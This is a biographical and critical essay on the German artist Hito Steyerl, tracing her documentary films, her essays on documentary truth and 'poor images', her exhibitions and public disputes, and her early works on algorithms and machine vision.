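# Hito Steyerl: filmmaker, artist and theorist of digital images

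## Film training, doctorate and early documentaries, 1987–2008

Hito Steyerl, born in Munich in 1966, is a German filmmaker, artist and essayist who studies how people make, copy and use images. According to the *Artist Profile* from Esther Schipper, a gallery that shows her work, she is currently professor for emergent digital media at the Munich art academy. Her views on artificial intelligence find readers partly because, as a documentary filmmaker, she had already asked what a picture can prove and what happens to that proof once strangers copy the picture. Those questions also apply to AI image generators, which use no camera and no real scene to make pictures that look like photographs.

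### Tokyo, Munich, Vienna

Steyerl studied camera at the Academy of Visual Arts in Tokyo from 1987 to 1990 and documentary film at the Hochschule für Fernsehen und Film in Munich from 1992 to 1998, according to the biography in sixpackfilm's *Hito Steyerl*. The documentary platform DAFilms lists the directors Imamura Shohei and Hara Kazuo among her teachers in Tokyo. In 1990 and 1991 she worked for the director Wim Wenders on *Until the End of the World*, as assistant director and as production and technical coordinator. San José Museum of Art's *Hito Steyerl. When Fiction Becomes Reality* also mentions early stints as a stuntwoman and a bouncer.

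Sources use two names for the Tokyo school. *Hito Steyerl*, from the arts foundation Luma, and sixpackfilm both call it the "Academy of Visual Arts", while Artists at Risk's *Filmmaker and writer based in Berlin* calls it the "Japan Institute of the Moving Image". These are most likely older and newer names for the same school, which Imamura founded.

Steyerl began her doctorate after film school, when she had already been making documentaries for most of a decade. Ocula, an art magazine, dates her thesis work at the Academy of Fine Arts in Vienna to 2001–2003, and Luma dates her PhD in philosophy to 2003. Some online biographies place Vienna before the film schools, but these dates rule that out.

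### Färber, Farocki and the essay film

At the Munich school Steyerl studied with the film historian Helmut Färber, whom she has described as a more direct influence than the better-known Harun Farocki. Färber, born in 1937, wrote for the journal *Filmkritik* and taught in Munich and Berlin, according to the Harun Farocki Institut's *HaFI 004* (2017). In *An Approach by Helmut Färber* (2007), the documentary filmmaker Gerhard Friedl describes what a course was like. The class spent several days on one film at an editing table. They ran two minutes forward, then the same stretch in reverse, then barely a minute. Students took turns operating the table and choosing what to work on. When someone had an idea, the group returned to the film to test it. They had to draw their criteria from the footage rather than from a ready-made theory.

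Farocki (1944–2014), a German filmmaker whom Steyerl calls a mentor, had also learned from Färber, whom he met in the 1970s. According to the publisher's note to Friedl's text, close analysis at the editing table became central to Farocki's teaching too. His influence on Steyerl therefore overlaps a good deal with Färber's.

Farocki and Steyerl made essay films, nonfiction films that develop an argument through a personal voice, found footage and montage (joining shots so that the join itself makes a point). In *Software After Effects*, the critic Ed Halter (2015) says such a film "puts the tracing of a conceptual line at its center" and borrows freely from other kinds of film to do it. In *Workers Leaving the Factory* (1995), Farocki compiled a century of shots of people walking out of factory gates, starting with the Lumière brothers' film of 1895, to examine what filmmakers have used that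 image for. A conventional documentary about a factory might instead follow the workers through a day.

Halter also sees a difference between Steyerl and her mentor. Farocki cared most about how people produce images, and his films keep returning to the world in front of the lens, while Steyerl cared increasingly about distribution, meaning who passes an image on and what effect it has when it arrives. In *Is Shakespeare Fake News?*, an interview with Greenberger (2020), Steyerl recalled a phone video of Farocki running a workshop for children a couple of weeks before his death, and praised his gift for explaining very complicated things without condescension. Her earlier tribute, *Beginnings* (Steyerl, 2014), argues that the opening of a film should contain its whole problem in the simplest form.

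### "Die leere Mitte" (1998)

Her own film *Die leere Mitte* ("The Empty Centre"), made sixteen years earlier, opens in just that way. It runs for about an hour and takes place around Potsdamer Platz, the square in central Berlin that the Wall had cut through and that developers were rebuilding in the 1990s. Near the start, a picture of the Wall dissolves into a picture of the building site.

The migration researcher Mark Terkessidis gives the fullest description of the film in a 2020 catalogue essay. Steyerl walks the area with a camera and talks to the people there. Punks who have parked their trailers on the former death strip refuse to give their names for fear of penalties, and they know the finished square will have no room for them. Construction workers from the union IG Bau march against wage undercutting by foreign labour. Some of them shout racist slogans, and others object. Two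 students of Chinese origin, Dong Yang and Huan Zhu, discuss architecture and exclusion with Steyerl. She keeps a moment near the end when Dong Yang dismisses one of her questions as a bit boring.

Between these encounters, the film turns to the earlier history of the same site. Bayume Mohamed Husen waited tables amid exotic décor at Haus Vaterland, a pleasure palace that once stood there. He had been a soldier for the Germans in colonial East Africa, and he later played Black characters for the Nazi film industry. Friedrich Hollaender wrote a hit song about painting one's body black and travelling to Fiji, a few years before he had to flee Germany because he was Jewish. Steyerl also includes the Berlin conferences of 1878 and 1884, at which the powers drew borders in Europe and then overseas. She recounts at length the story of the Indian legion in the Waffen-SS, whose members the Nazi leadership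 otherwise regarded as racially inferior.

In Terkessidis's reading, the film's thesis is that when borders fall, new ones appear that draw on old divisions. German reunification removed a wall but also deepened the division between Germans and people whom other Germans did not count as German. Steyerl borrows the film's stated aim, to found "a tradition of lost causes" and give names to the nameless, from Siegfried Kracauer, the film theorist who fled Nazi Germany.

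Terkessidis, who admires the film and was writing for a museum's retrospective, says that its links between places are associative and that Steyerl makes no claim to completeness. A dissolve can show that exclusion happened repeatedly on the same ground, but not that the exclusion of 1884 caused the exclusion of 1994. The method works well for recovering the histories of particular people, especially Husen, which the rebuilt square would otherwise have hidden.

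Steyerl faced a harder problem with evidence in *Normalität 1–X* (1999–2003), which consists of ten short chapters on antisemitic and racist attacks in Germany and Austria, among them the desecration of Jewish graves. The seventh chapter is about a pipe-bomb attack in Düsseldorf on immigrants, some of them Jewish. In it, she gives up looking for pictures. The screen stays black or shows something the viewer can't make out, and she asks, "How can we see the structure of violence?" A camera records only what is in front of it, so it can't record a pattern of attacks over ten years.

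### What a photograph proves

Unlike a drawing, a photograph is evidence of its subject because light from the subject left a mark on the film, much as a foot leaves a print in sand. Theorists call this physical link indexicality. It means that something was in front of the camera, though a photographer can still mislead by staging or cropping the scene.

Steyerl took up this link in *Documentarism as Politics of Truth*, an essay from 2003, the last year of her doctorate. It starts from the philosopher Michel Foucault's idea that every society has procedures for sorting true statements from false ones, and that power shapes these procedures. Her example is the pictures shown to the UN Security Council in 2002 and 2003 as evidence about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. There, she writes, "politics is not made from truth, but truth from politics."

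As Halter sets out, the essay also argues that the powerful cannot make a photograph prove whatever they want, because it can hold facts they did not intend it to hold. Photographs that prisoners smuggled out of Nazi concentration camps contradicted the regime's account because they carried a trace of what it denied. Steyerl keeps both points but leans toward the first, holding that even a genuine trace gets its meaning largely from how people use it. By the 2000s, governments were using real pictures of real suffering to justify invasions.

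### "November" (2004)

In *November*, a 25-minute film, Steyerl tests that claim on the picture of a friend. Teresa Retzer's *Hito Steyerl*, an essay on the artist's changing view of media, treats the film as Steyerl's entry into contemporary art, because her earlier films had mostly played at documentary festivals and she made this one for the European art biennial Manifesta 5 in San Sebastián.

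Steyerl and Andrea Wolf were close friends as teenagers in Bavaria. According to ArtReview's *Hito Steyerl* (2014), Wolf left Germany after an investigation linked her to the 1993 bombing of Weiterstadt prison, the last attack by the left-wing Red Army Faction. In 1996 she joined the women's army of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which was fighting the Turkish state. She died in 1998 after a firefight with the Turkish army in Eastern Anatolia, in what ArtReview considers an extralegal execution.

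The film begins with silent Super-8 footage from a feminist martial-arts film that Steyerl shot in 1983, when she was seventeen. Wolf played one of the leads. The earlier film consisted only of fight scenes, in which the women fight with bare hands and the men have weapons.

The next version of Wolf appears in a video that a German-Kurdish documentary maker recorded in the Kurdish region of Turkey shortly before her death. She is now fighting in a real war, and she explains her politics. Another version appears on a PKK placard that honours her as a martyr under her assumed name, Şehît Ronahî. Wolf's body never came back to Germany, but supporters there carried the placard through the streets next to portraits of the party's co-founder Abdullah Öcalan. The last version is in the state's files, where Wolf was still officially a terrorist living underground because neither Germany nor Turkey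 had acknowledged her death when the film came out.

Steyerl sets this beside a story about the actor Bruce Lee. In Lee's last film, released five years after his death, the hero fakes his death, and the producers used footage of Lee's actual funeral for the fictional one. Some fans concluded that Lee had faked his death too. In Wolf's case, Retzer points out, governments are declining to accept a death. The voice-over suggests that Germany had a motive, because it presented itself as neutral while supplying arms to Turkey, and an inquiry into how Wolf died would have had to address whose weapons killed her. Steyerl's narration also accuses Turkish troops of raping, torturing and killing Wolf and her comrades, allegations that no official investigation had settled.

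The title refers to the month after October, the month of the Russian Revolution. ArtReview describes it as a time when possibilities narrow and struggles become almost impossible to state clearly. Steyerl includes herself in the confusion. The Düsseldorf museum Kunstsammlung Nordrhein-Westfalen (2020) quotes a line from the German voice-over in its press material: "I am not telling the story, it is telling me."

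Two readings of all this are on offer, and one goes further than the other. Halter says that by the end, what is most real about Wolf's image is the effects it has in each new setting, more than any access it gives to Wolf. ArtReview holds that neither the fight film nor the martyr poster can claim authenticity, because both illustrate an ideology. That's fair as a description of the two pictures. It would be a mistake to extend it to the events. Somebody killed Andrea Wolf in a particular way on a particular day, and the film's anger depends on that being a matter of fact which two states preferred to leave alone. The study of circulation explains how a girl in a home movie became an icon. It can't explain how she died, and Steyerl doesn't pretend otherwise. (Kurdish subjects return two decades later in *Mechanical Kurds*, a work about AI.)

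### "Lovely Andrea" (2007)

*Lovely Andrea*, a half-hour film shown at documenta 12, the large exhibition in Kassel, follows Steyerl's search for a missing photograph of herself that she only dimly remembers. It again includes scenes from the 1983 fight film, in which Wolf appears, and the title includes Wolf's first name.

The themes are military violence and pornographic exploitation. Steyerl condensed both into a companion piece, *Red Alert*, in which three monitors show nothing but red, standing for terror alerts and red-light districts. In *November* the person was gone but the image was everywhere, whereas here the person is alive, holding the camera and searching for an image she has lost track of. Halter groups the two films because each starts by asking about a picture's link to a past life and ends up studying where the picture has gone since. The art historian Hal Foster, whom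 Retzer quotes, saw in both a way of uncovering an "occluded reality". Retzer emphasises that Steyerl mixes documentary technique with the symbols of fiction, so that viewers notice how a film gets them to believe it.

### "Die Farbe der Wahrheit" (2008)

Steyerl gathered the theory behind these films in a German book, *Die Farbe der Wahrheit. Dokumentarismen im Kunstfeld* ("The Colour of Truth: Documentarisms in the Art Field"). Sources differ on how it relates to her Vienna thesis. Retzer treats the two as one work, a 2003 dissertation published in 2008. The German National Library's entry for the 2010 reprint, in Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek's *Die Farbe der Wahrheit* (2010), classes the 156-page volume as a collection of essays, and Kunstsammlung Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Lectures* lists it among four books that collect texts she had published in various places. The university biography,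 Berlin University of the Arts' *Prof. Dr. phil. Hito Steyerl*, mentions the thesis and the book without connecting them. An article from the year of the doctorate, Steyerl (2003), in *Politics of Truth*, already has the subtitle "Documentarism in the Art Field". Most likely, the book grew out of the doctoral research and is not simply the thesis in print.

One of the book's chapters, "Die dokumentarische Unschärferelation", takes its title from the German name for Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. *Unschärfe* also means blur. Steyerl's *Documentary uncertainty* (2011), an English essay first published in 2007, sets out the same idea. In the first days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a CNN correspondent held a phone camera out of an armoured vehicle and announced that nobody had ever broadcast live like this before. Viewers saw green and brown blotches. Steyerl draws from this the principle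 that the more immediate documentary pictures become, the less there is to see in them.

The essay then turns to an old dispute between realists, who hold that a camera can capture what is out there, and constructivists, who hold that documentaries express the power of the people who make them. Steyerl rejects both positions as they stand, because realists have passed off propaganda as fact and constructivists end up unable to tell a fact from a lie. Her solution follows Descartes, who looked for the one thing he couldn't doubt and found that it was the fact that he was doubting. She argues that viewers always wonder whether a documentary is true, and that this doubt is the one dependable feature of the form. Goethe-Institut's *Bullet hail of images* concludes from the book that an artist who still wants to document should show this doubt rather than try to dispel it.

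In *Introduction* (2011), Steyerl and the curator Maria Lind call it a double bind that documentary images have more power than ever while people trust them less and less. A viewer can disbelieve a clip and still be frightened by it, and fear is enough to win support for a war.

Steyerl thinks some truth remains in the form of the images. The CNN blotches show almost nothing of Iraq, yet she calls them "perfectly true documents" of the general uncertainty of the time. That claim is too broad, because if a blurred picture is true whenever the age is uncertain, it's hard to think of a blurred picture that would be false. The comparison with physics is also only a metaphor. The blotches came from the pictures' low resolution, and the doubt has continued even though phone cameras have since become sharp.

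A narrower version of the claim, which Terkessidis cites from the book, is much more convincing. It holds that an image's form accurately shows how and under what conditions it was made. From the blotches, a viewer could learn that the correspondent was using a phone, was riding with the army, and had accepted the army's restrictions in order to be there. The blotches are still a kind of indexical evidence, but of how the picture was made rather than of its subject. A year after the book, Steyerl applied the same approach to degraded digital copies, which she named "poor images".

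## Essays on digital images, museum exhibitions and honors, 2009–2023

### "In Defense of the Poor Image" (2009)

A poor image is a low-resolution digital copy that loses quality and reaches more people as it circulates. Someone rips a film from a DVD, compresses it for a slow connection and uploads it, and a stranger adds subtitles and uploads it again. Steyerl (2009) begins *In Defense of the Poor Image* by describing a class society of images, in which resolution determines rank and such copies have low standing. Her first example is an actor in a Woody Allen film who can't find work because he is permanently out of focus. She puts cinema at the top and compares it to a brand's flagship store, where customers get the expensive version in expensive surroundings, while DVDs, broadcasts and web clips are the cheaper lines.

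Film lovers who accept only 35 mm prints help to maintain this order. Steyerl recalls a conference speaker who refused to show clips from a film by the British documentary maker Humphrey Jennings because the venue had no proper film projection. The speaker had a working DVD player and projector, but the audience had to imagine the clips.

For many films, though, a bad copy was the only one that most people could see. Steyerl argues that from about the 1980s, commercial pressure pushed experimental films and essay films out of cinemas and off television. They survived in archives and on VHS tapes that enthusiasts shared. When some states broke up or privatised their institutions, their film archives lost the bodies that had looked after them. Streaming and file-sharing then brought much of this material back. When Steyerl was writing, people could download Chris Marker's film essays from at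 least twenty torrents. Since the alternative was usually not seeing his films at all, her defence of bad copies is hard to fault on this point.

She then proposes another way to value an image, by its speed, intensity and spread. The people who convert, subtitle and re-edit a film become partly its authors, and sharing the film links its scattered viewers. Steyerl calls these links "visual bonds", a term she borrows from the Soviet filmmaker Dziga Vertov, who hoped that cinema would create them between the workers of the world.

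The same qualities also suit business. Small, fast files carry hate speech and spam as easily as Chris Marker's films, and the volunteers who improve them are doing unpaid production work. A compressed clip also fits an economy that, in Steyerl's words, thrives on "compressed attention spans" and on previews rather than screenings. She cites conceptual art as a precedent, since its makers gave up objects partly to resist the market and then found that the market could sell ideas too. She concludes that the poor image is about defiance but also about conformism and exploitation.

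An example in her own footnotes counts against ranking images by resolution alone. News broadcasters value low-resolution pictures highly because blur suggests urgency, as it did in the CNN footage from Iraq. Who is showing an image, and why, also matters a great deal. The essay also gives little attention to filmmakers who might want payment or a say in how their work circulates. She writes that their works return as poor images "whether they like it or not".

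Steyerl later gave up much of the hope herself. She told Yerebekan (2019), in *Hito Steyerl with Osman Can Yerebekan*, that she had once expected some redemption, or at least pleasure, from working with glitches and bad images. By 2019 she thought that people could immediately turn anything on the internet into a weapon, and she had stopped using such material. This changes the mood of the 2009 essay more than its analysis, which already included hate speech. The term "poor image" has lasted. Wessel (2023), in *Poor Power Images in the Work of Hito Steyerl*, extends Steyerl's definition, "a copy in motion", to contemporary, mostly digital images. But if every picture that circulates is poor, the word no longer distinguishes those of the lowest quality.

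### "The Wretched of the Screen" (2012)

Steyerl reprinted the essay in *The Wretched of the Screen*, a collection of eleven essays whose title adapts that of Frantz Fanon's anticolonial book *The Wretched of the Earth*. The collection's main thesis is that images belong to the same economy as the people who make and watch them. The politics of an image therefore lies in how people produce, trade and use it, as well as in what it shows.

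In *Politics of Art*, Steyerl examines museums and biennials as workplaces and looks at the services they perform, rather than looking for politics in an artwork's subject, such as a war or a strike, as people usually do. A new museum of contemporary art can make an authoritarian government look modern, and building one is much easier than reform. Art workers are often interns and freelancers who work for little or nothing because they love art, and Steyerl compares them to the "shock workers" whom Soviet propaganda praised for their enthusiasm. Even an exhibition about exploitation may rely on exploited workers to install it. The argument is good, though awkward for an artist whose own museum career was growing.

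### "How Not to Be Seen" (2013) and "Factory of the Sun" (2015)

A sharp picture may give its subject status, but it also makes the subject easier to find. *How Not to Be Seen: A Fucking Didactic Educational .MOV File* is about the advantages of being too small or too blurred for a camera to make out. The video, which lasts just under sixteen minutes, parodies an instructional film, with a computer-generated voice teaching five lessons in invisibility. Its title comes from a Monty Python sketch.

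The first lesson, on making something invisible to a camera, introduces the calibration targets in the California desert, patterns of bars on the ground that the US Air Force used to test how much detail its aerial cameras could pick up. Such a camera cannot pick up anything smaller than a pixel, and performers later appear with pixel-like boxes over their heads. The second lesson is about hiding in plain sight. In the third, on becoming a picture, Steyerl smears green paint on her face, which disappears when the editing software replaces everything green with a background, the way a television studio puts a weather map behind a presenter.

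In the fourth lesson, the voice lists ways to disappear: living in a gated community, being a woman over fifty, being made to vanish by the state as an enemy. The deadpan list puts people who pay for privacy next to people who are overlooked and people who have been killed. Viewers of *November* will think of Andrea Wolf. In the fifth lesson, on merging into a world made of pictures, ghostly figures wander through the kind of computer-generated scenery architects use to sell buildings.

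*Factory of the Sun*, which Steyerl made for the German pavilion at the 2015 Venice Biennale, is about the work that goes into images. Visitors lay on deckchairs in a dark room crossed by a grid of glowing blue lines, as if inside a video game. In the film, workers are forced to dance in a motion-capture studio, where cameras and sensors record their movements as data and the system turns them into artificial sunshine. The narrator, a game programmer called Yulia, talks about her brother, whose home-made dance videos spread online until animated characters were copying his steps. In a fictional news item, a bank's drone shoots a protester. Davis (2019), in *Why Hito Steyerl's Near-Mystical Denunciation of the NRA*, cites the film as a case where her art reads as a "spooky illustration" of her theory. That description is partly fair, since the dancers are a more theatrical version of the unpaid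 volunteers in the 2009 essay, though the film's humor is better.

In the press kit for the Akademie der Künste's *Käthe Kollwitz Prize 2019* (2019), the curator Florian Ebner describes the pavilion's launch before a full hall in Berlin in February 2015. The expensive animated website meant to introduce the artists wouldn't start, and Steyerl helped the moderator out by explaining that breakdowns are a basic part of a technology that companies sell on promises.

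Steyerl became professor for experimental film and video at Berlin University of the Arts in 2011. She had been a visiting professor for gender and cultural studies there from 2001 to 2003. Uniarts Helsinki's *Honorary doctor Hito Steyerl* still lists the Berlin post as current in 2024, before her move to Munich. At the university she co-founded the Research Center for Proxy Politics, which ran from 2014 to 2017. A proxy is a stand-in, such as a server that hides a user's location or a bot that posts in someone's name. According to the gallery BANK, the center held workshops and ended with a conference and a book, *Proxy Politics: Power and Subversion in a Networked Age*.

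### "Duty Free Art" (2017)

Steyerl's second English collection, *Duty Free Art: Art in the Age of Planetary Civil War*, extends the argument of "Politics of Art" from labour to property. It mainly argues that contemporary art helps run the system of money and armed conflict that it often depicts, and that artists should free it from that role.

Steyerl opens the title essay, which e-flux published as *Duty-Free Art*, with the national museum, where a state displays a culture as its own. A 2015 lecture version uses WikiLeaks documents to connect the Louvre, the British Museum and the architect Rem Koolhaas with plans for a new art institution in Assad's Syria, according to the campaign site Artists for Assange. In the essay, she then turns to the Geneva freeport, a tax-free zone where collectors store art and which belongs to no nation in the usual sense. It takes up the yard and the fourth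 floor of an old storage building whose other floors are under a different jurisdiction. She suggests that its contents might rival those of a very large museum, though the public can't see them.

The title puns on "duty" as tax and as obligation. Steyerl argues that art in a freeport escapes tax but still has a duty to be an asset, just as art in a national museum has a duty to represent a nation. Truly duty-free art would have neither duty, and in a passage that Hurrell (2016) quotes, she imagines it free even of its authors and owners. Her closest real examples are two art buildings in south-eastern Turkey, in Diyarbakır and Suruç, that became refugee shelters, although nobody had designed them for that use.

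Steyerl had a personal reason to care about storage. *Liberation day* (Judah, 2017) reports that a collector had put one of her works in a freeport and that she protested publicly. But the essay contains little that she uncovered herself. She told Yerebekan that her visit to Geneva produced almost nothing because people there could see at once that she wasn't a client. She says she is not an investigative journalist and mostly puts together facts that are already public. The essay calls the often-repeated claim that the freeport holds thousands of Picassos a rumour.

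Reviewers of *Duty Free Art* found its analysis stronger than its proposals. The Brooklyn Rail's *Hito Steyerl's Duty Free Art* (2018) calls the political proposals, such as artist fees and paid internships, "tepid and local in scale" compared with the crises the book describes. ArtReview's reviewer (2017) disputes the economics. Steyerl describes a capitalism that is speeding up, but the reviewer sees a stagnant one, in which the rich buy art because they have nothing more productive to do with their money. Freeports fit the reviewer's account better, since the art in them stays in storage. Steyerl's main point holds under either theory, because art used to store wealth still has a duty.

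### "I Will Survive" and the prizes

The retrospective *I Will Survive* opened in September 2020 at K21, a contemporary art museum in Düsseldorf, and travelled to the Centre Pompidou in Paris in 2021 and the Stedelijk Museum in Amsterdam in 2022. Emre (2022), in *Hito Steyerl's Digital Visions*, counts it among the biggest shows of her career. Steyerl made some of the new work about the pandemic. In the catalogue text *Dance Dance Rebellion*, the designer Ghraowi explains that one part, *Dancing Mania*, is a simulation that draws on the "civil violence" models of Joshua Epstein, a professor of epidemiology in New York. Epstein's models calculate the outcome and length of a rebellion from numbers for grievance, deterrence and the legitimacy of the government. Steyerl keeps the idea of a computed crowd but rejects those parameters.

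Steyerl won the EYE Prize of the Dutch film museum in 2015. In 2019 she won the Käthe Kollwitz Prize of the Akademie der Künste in Berlin, which came with 12,000 euros and an exhibition. The jury praised her for combining "physical, visual, and intellectual impulses" as few other artists do. The magazine ArtReview ranked her first in its 2017 list of the most influential people in art and second in 2023. Davis thinks calling an artist the most powerful person in art stretches the meaning of "powerful" too far. Steyerl told Uniarts Helsinki that such lists belong to "a parallel quantum reality" that she isn't part of.

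In his speech for the Kollwitz award, Ebner asked whether such prizes let the art world appropriate its critics. Museums commissioned Steyerl's criticism, which made it harder to tell when it affected them.

### "Drill" at the Park Avenue Armory (2019)

In *Drill*, a 21-minute film made for three large screens in the main hall of the Park Avenue Armory in New York, Steyerl looks for the building's connection to American gun violence. The Armory, now an arts venue, began as the headquarters of a wealthy National Guard regiment. The historian Anna Duensing walks through its rooms and points out a portrait of Alexander Shaler, an officer of the regiment who served as president of the National Rifle Association (NRA) in the 1870s. The NRA, founded in 1871, is now the main American gun lobby. Between these scenes, survivors of shootings and gun control campaigners speak about their lives, and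 a marching band from Yale plays music that a composer derived from data on gun violence.

The Armory had commissioned the film and did not object to it. Its president, Rebecca Robertson, praised Steyerl in the announcement in NY Art Beat's *Hito Steyerl "Drill"* (2019) for examining "the underlying systems of power". But in Hyperallergic's *Hito Steyerl's Indictment of the Park Avenue Armory's Ties to Gun Violence*, the reviewer complains that the film makes the Armory both hero and villain and ends up redeeming it. The activists relate their traumas to an institution that probably none of them had visited before, and viewers learn their names only from the credits. The reviewer also wonders whether Steyerl thought of investigating the Armory's present board.

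Davis objects that the NRA of 1871 was a club for improving marksmanship, and that it supported gun control until the 1970s. In Davis's view, Shaler's portrait therefore explains little about the modern lobby, and the film relies on the unease that the NRA's name provokes. Steyerl told Yerebekan that the early NRA was indeed "totally different", and that the connection gave her a context for bringing into the building people affected by gun violence, who now campaign against it.

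That's a good reason for the interviews, and Davis too admires the survivors' testimony. But it doesn't justify the spotlights Steyerl put on the relevant paintings in the Armory's rooms, which present an old coincidence of membership as a revelation. *Die leere Mitte* also linked events through a shared site, but it focused on the histories of the people, while here the furniture distracts from them.

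Steyerl was more practical about museum money in general. Yerebekan asked about the Sackler family and the Serpentine Galleries in London, where her exhibition *Power Plants* had been on show that year. Steyerl said that arguing over one donor at a time would only lead from one case to the next. She wanted museum associations to set common rules, with ethics committees and no donors' names on buildings that taxpayers had largely paid for.

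### The refused Federal Cross of Merit (2021)

In September 2021 Steyerl turned down the Federal Cross of Merit, one of Germany's highest civilian honours, and explained why in an open letter in the weekly *Die Zeit*. She complained that during the pandemic she hadn't been able to meet any students for almost three semesters, yet as a director she could have shot commercials or reality TV without difficulty, according to HOLO's *Hito Steyerl Declines Germany's Highest Civil Honour in Protest* (2021). She asked how the government was defining "system relevance", the official term for work that had to continue.

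By then the government had committed about two billion euros to Neustart Kultur, a rescue programme for the arts, which counters the charge that it abandoned culture financially. But Steyerl's example is about which activities the rules allowed, and a grant does little for a film school if its students can't enter the building.

### The withdrawal from documenta fifteen (2022)

The conflict at documenta fifteen, the 2022 edition of the Kassel exhibition, was much more serious. Months before the opening, a blog accused the organisers of antisemitism because they had included Palestinian artists who supported a boycott of Israel. The curators, the Indonesian collective ruangrupa, rejected the charge as a bad-faith attack. documenta planned a series of talks on antisemitism and anti-Palestinian racism, then cancelled it in April, reportedly after the Central Council of Jews in Germany complained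 that the line-up was biased. Vandals broke into the Palestinian artists' exhibition space.

The exhibition opened in June. *People's Justice* (2002), a banner about sixty feet long by another Indonesian collective, Taring Padi, hung in Kassel's central square. Visitors found antisemitic caricatures on it, and documenta took it down. Ruangrupa, which had denied the earlier accusations, now admitted that it had failed to spot a figure that "evokes classical stereotypes of antisemitism", according to WTOP's *Curators apologize for antisemitic work at German art show* (2022).

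Steyerl, who was showing the video *Animal Spirits*, withdrew in July. Hyperallergic's *Documenta Controversy Continues as Hito Steyerl Withdraws Work* quotes her letter to the organisers, in which she wrote that she had no confidence in their ability "to mediate and translate complexity". She accused them of repeatedly refusing a sustained debate and of refusing mediation in practice, and she did not want to support their lack of accountability for the antisemitic content. The letter also objected to the "unsafe and underpaid working conditions" of some staff (The Art Newspaper, 2022). That objection comes directly from "Politics of Art". Days before she withdrew, Meron Mendel, director of the Anne Frank educational centre in Frankfurt, had resigned as documenta's adviser because he saw no serious will to work through what had happened.

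documenta's spokesperson answered Mendel but did not address Steyerl's withdrawal. The spokesperson said that everyone involved had agreed on a common path of clarification, that the curators were now reviewing the works, and that another public meeting would follow. The director, Sabine Schormann, had already admitted breaking a promise that the show would contain no antisemitic content. On 15 July the supervisory board and Schormann agreed to end her contract immediately, according to a statement from documenta (2022).

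The fullest defence of the exhibition came from the committee that had chosen ruangrupa. In documenta's *The statement of Finding Committee*, its members reject antisemitism and what they call its "instrumentalization" to deflect criticism of Israel. They describe the pressure from politicians and the press as unbearable. The vandalism and the early attacks on Palestinian artists give that complaint some weight. But the statement does not address Steyerl's objection, which was to the lack of a proper debate. The cancelled talks were to have covered racism against Palestinians as well. She had written an essay for them on the Nazi pasts of several of documenta's founders, and published it in *Die Zeit* instead.

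Steyerl told Hyperallergic that she had bought back a work from the Julia Stoschek Collection in Berlin in a dispute over how the collector described her own family's ties to Nazi Germany. In 2023 Steyerl was to receive the Hugo Ball Prize, named after a founder of Dada who had written antisemitic passages. Hyperallergic reports that the organisers, at her request, replaced that year's award with a panel on antisemitism and racism.

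## Algorithms and AI enter the work, 2016–2023

### "A Sea of Data" (2016)

Steyerl had written about poor images, which people copy and watch. From 2016 she turned to images that computers read, often without anyone looking at them, and later to images that computers make. *A Sea of Data* (Steyerl, 2016) starts with a picture from the files that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). It shows only static. British analysts had intercepted the scrambled video feed of an Israeli drone, and when they decoded this frame they found clouds.

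The NSA had more data than it could use, and an internal column described "truckloads of data" that contained no information. Software had to separate signal from noise, and Steyerl's main argument is that this involves political choices. She draws on the philosopher Jacques Rancière, who describes how the ancient Greeks counted the sounds of well-off local men as speech and those of women, slaves and foreigners as noise. In her modern example, consultants for a luxury hotel chain found that its frequent guests included a group of seventeen-year-olds from a rich Middle Eastern country. They dismissed the finding as "dirty data", meaning faulty records, until somebody discovered that it was true.

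The opposite mistake is apophenia, seeing patterns in random data, such as faces in clouds. Steyerl tells her readers to stare at the static until they see the sea at evening. According to the archive of the Berlin festival transmediale, she also tried this on a live audience, with a picture of random dots that she called her own "proprietary algorithm".

Google's engineers had done something similar by machine in 2015, with a technique called DeepDream. They took a neural network (software that learns from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers) that could already recognise objects, and gave it a picture of random noise. They altered the pixels slightly, over and over, in whatever direction raised the network's score for a chosen object, such as a banana. To get a recognisable result, they also had to require neighbouring pixels to resemble each other, as they do in photographs.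 Other DeepDream pictures filled up with eyes and animal faces. Steyerl treats them as documents of what people had trained the networks to find, and this is literally true. The standard training set of the time had more than a hundred dog breeds among its thousand categories, which helps explain the beagle she saw in a plate of spaghetti and meatballs.

Her most serious case is SKYNET, an NSA program that searched Pakistani phone records for terrorists. She cites an estimate that it may have wrongly flagged about 99,000 people, based on an error rate of 0.18 percent among 55 million. The data scientist Patrick Ball objected that the agency had very few known terrorists to train the model on, and that testing a model on its own training records proves nothing. Steyerl concedes that nobody outside the agency knows how it used the results, and that they were certainly not the only factor in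 choosing drone targets.

The end of the essay is less careful. Amani al-Nasasra lost most of her sight in an air strike on Gaza in 2012, and Steyerl proposes that the static documents the shadows al-Nasasra now sees. She proposes this after saying that the dates don't match and that the files contain no picture of the attack. The proposal works as a tribute to al-Nasasra, but as evidence it is apophenia, a term Steyerl has already explained to her readers.

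### "Hell Yeah We Fuck Die" (2016)

That same year, Steyerl made the installation *Hell Yeah We Fuck Die* for the São Paulo biennial. Andrew Kreps Gallery's *Hito Steyerl, INCERTEZA VIVA* compares its barriers to a training course for parkour, the sport of getting past urban obstacles. Three screens show clips from robotics laboratories, in which people and computer programs shove humanoid robots until they fall over. The stated purpose is to train machines that can rescue people from disaster zones. A critic for Studio International described scientists as "appearing to physically abuse their androids". Millions of people have watched such clips online, and many have left sympathetic comments.

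According to the credits, the title consists of the five most common words in English song titles since 2010. This must mean the most distinctive words, since the most common would surely include "the" and "love".

A second video, *Robots Today*, is set in the Kurdish south-east of Turkey. Ebner, Gaensheimer and colleagues, in *I Will Survive*, the catalogue of the 2020 retrospective, describe the destruction of much of Sur, the old town of Diyarbakır, during fighting between the Turkish state and Kurdish militants from late 2015 to March 2016. Over pictures of Sur's streets, a child asks Siri, Apple's voice assistant, who expropriated the houses and drove out the residents. Siri answers with the time, 12:48. Steyerl also asks the software a broader question, about the role of computer technology in war, according to Nicola Torke in the archive of Skulptur Projekte Münster, which showed the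 work in 2017.

The region has its own history of robots. The engineer al-Jazari, from the nearby town of Cizre, worked at the court in Diyarbakır and completed a book on mechanical devices in the early thirteenth century. One device was a boat of mechanical musicians for a palace pool. Its flute player and servant girls performed about every half hour. A local researcher who named streets, a mosque and a library after al-Jazari tells Steyerl that he was tortured for seventeen days because the authorities wanted to present him as a PKK member.

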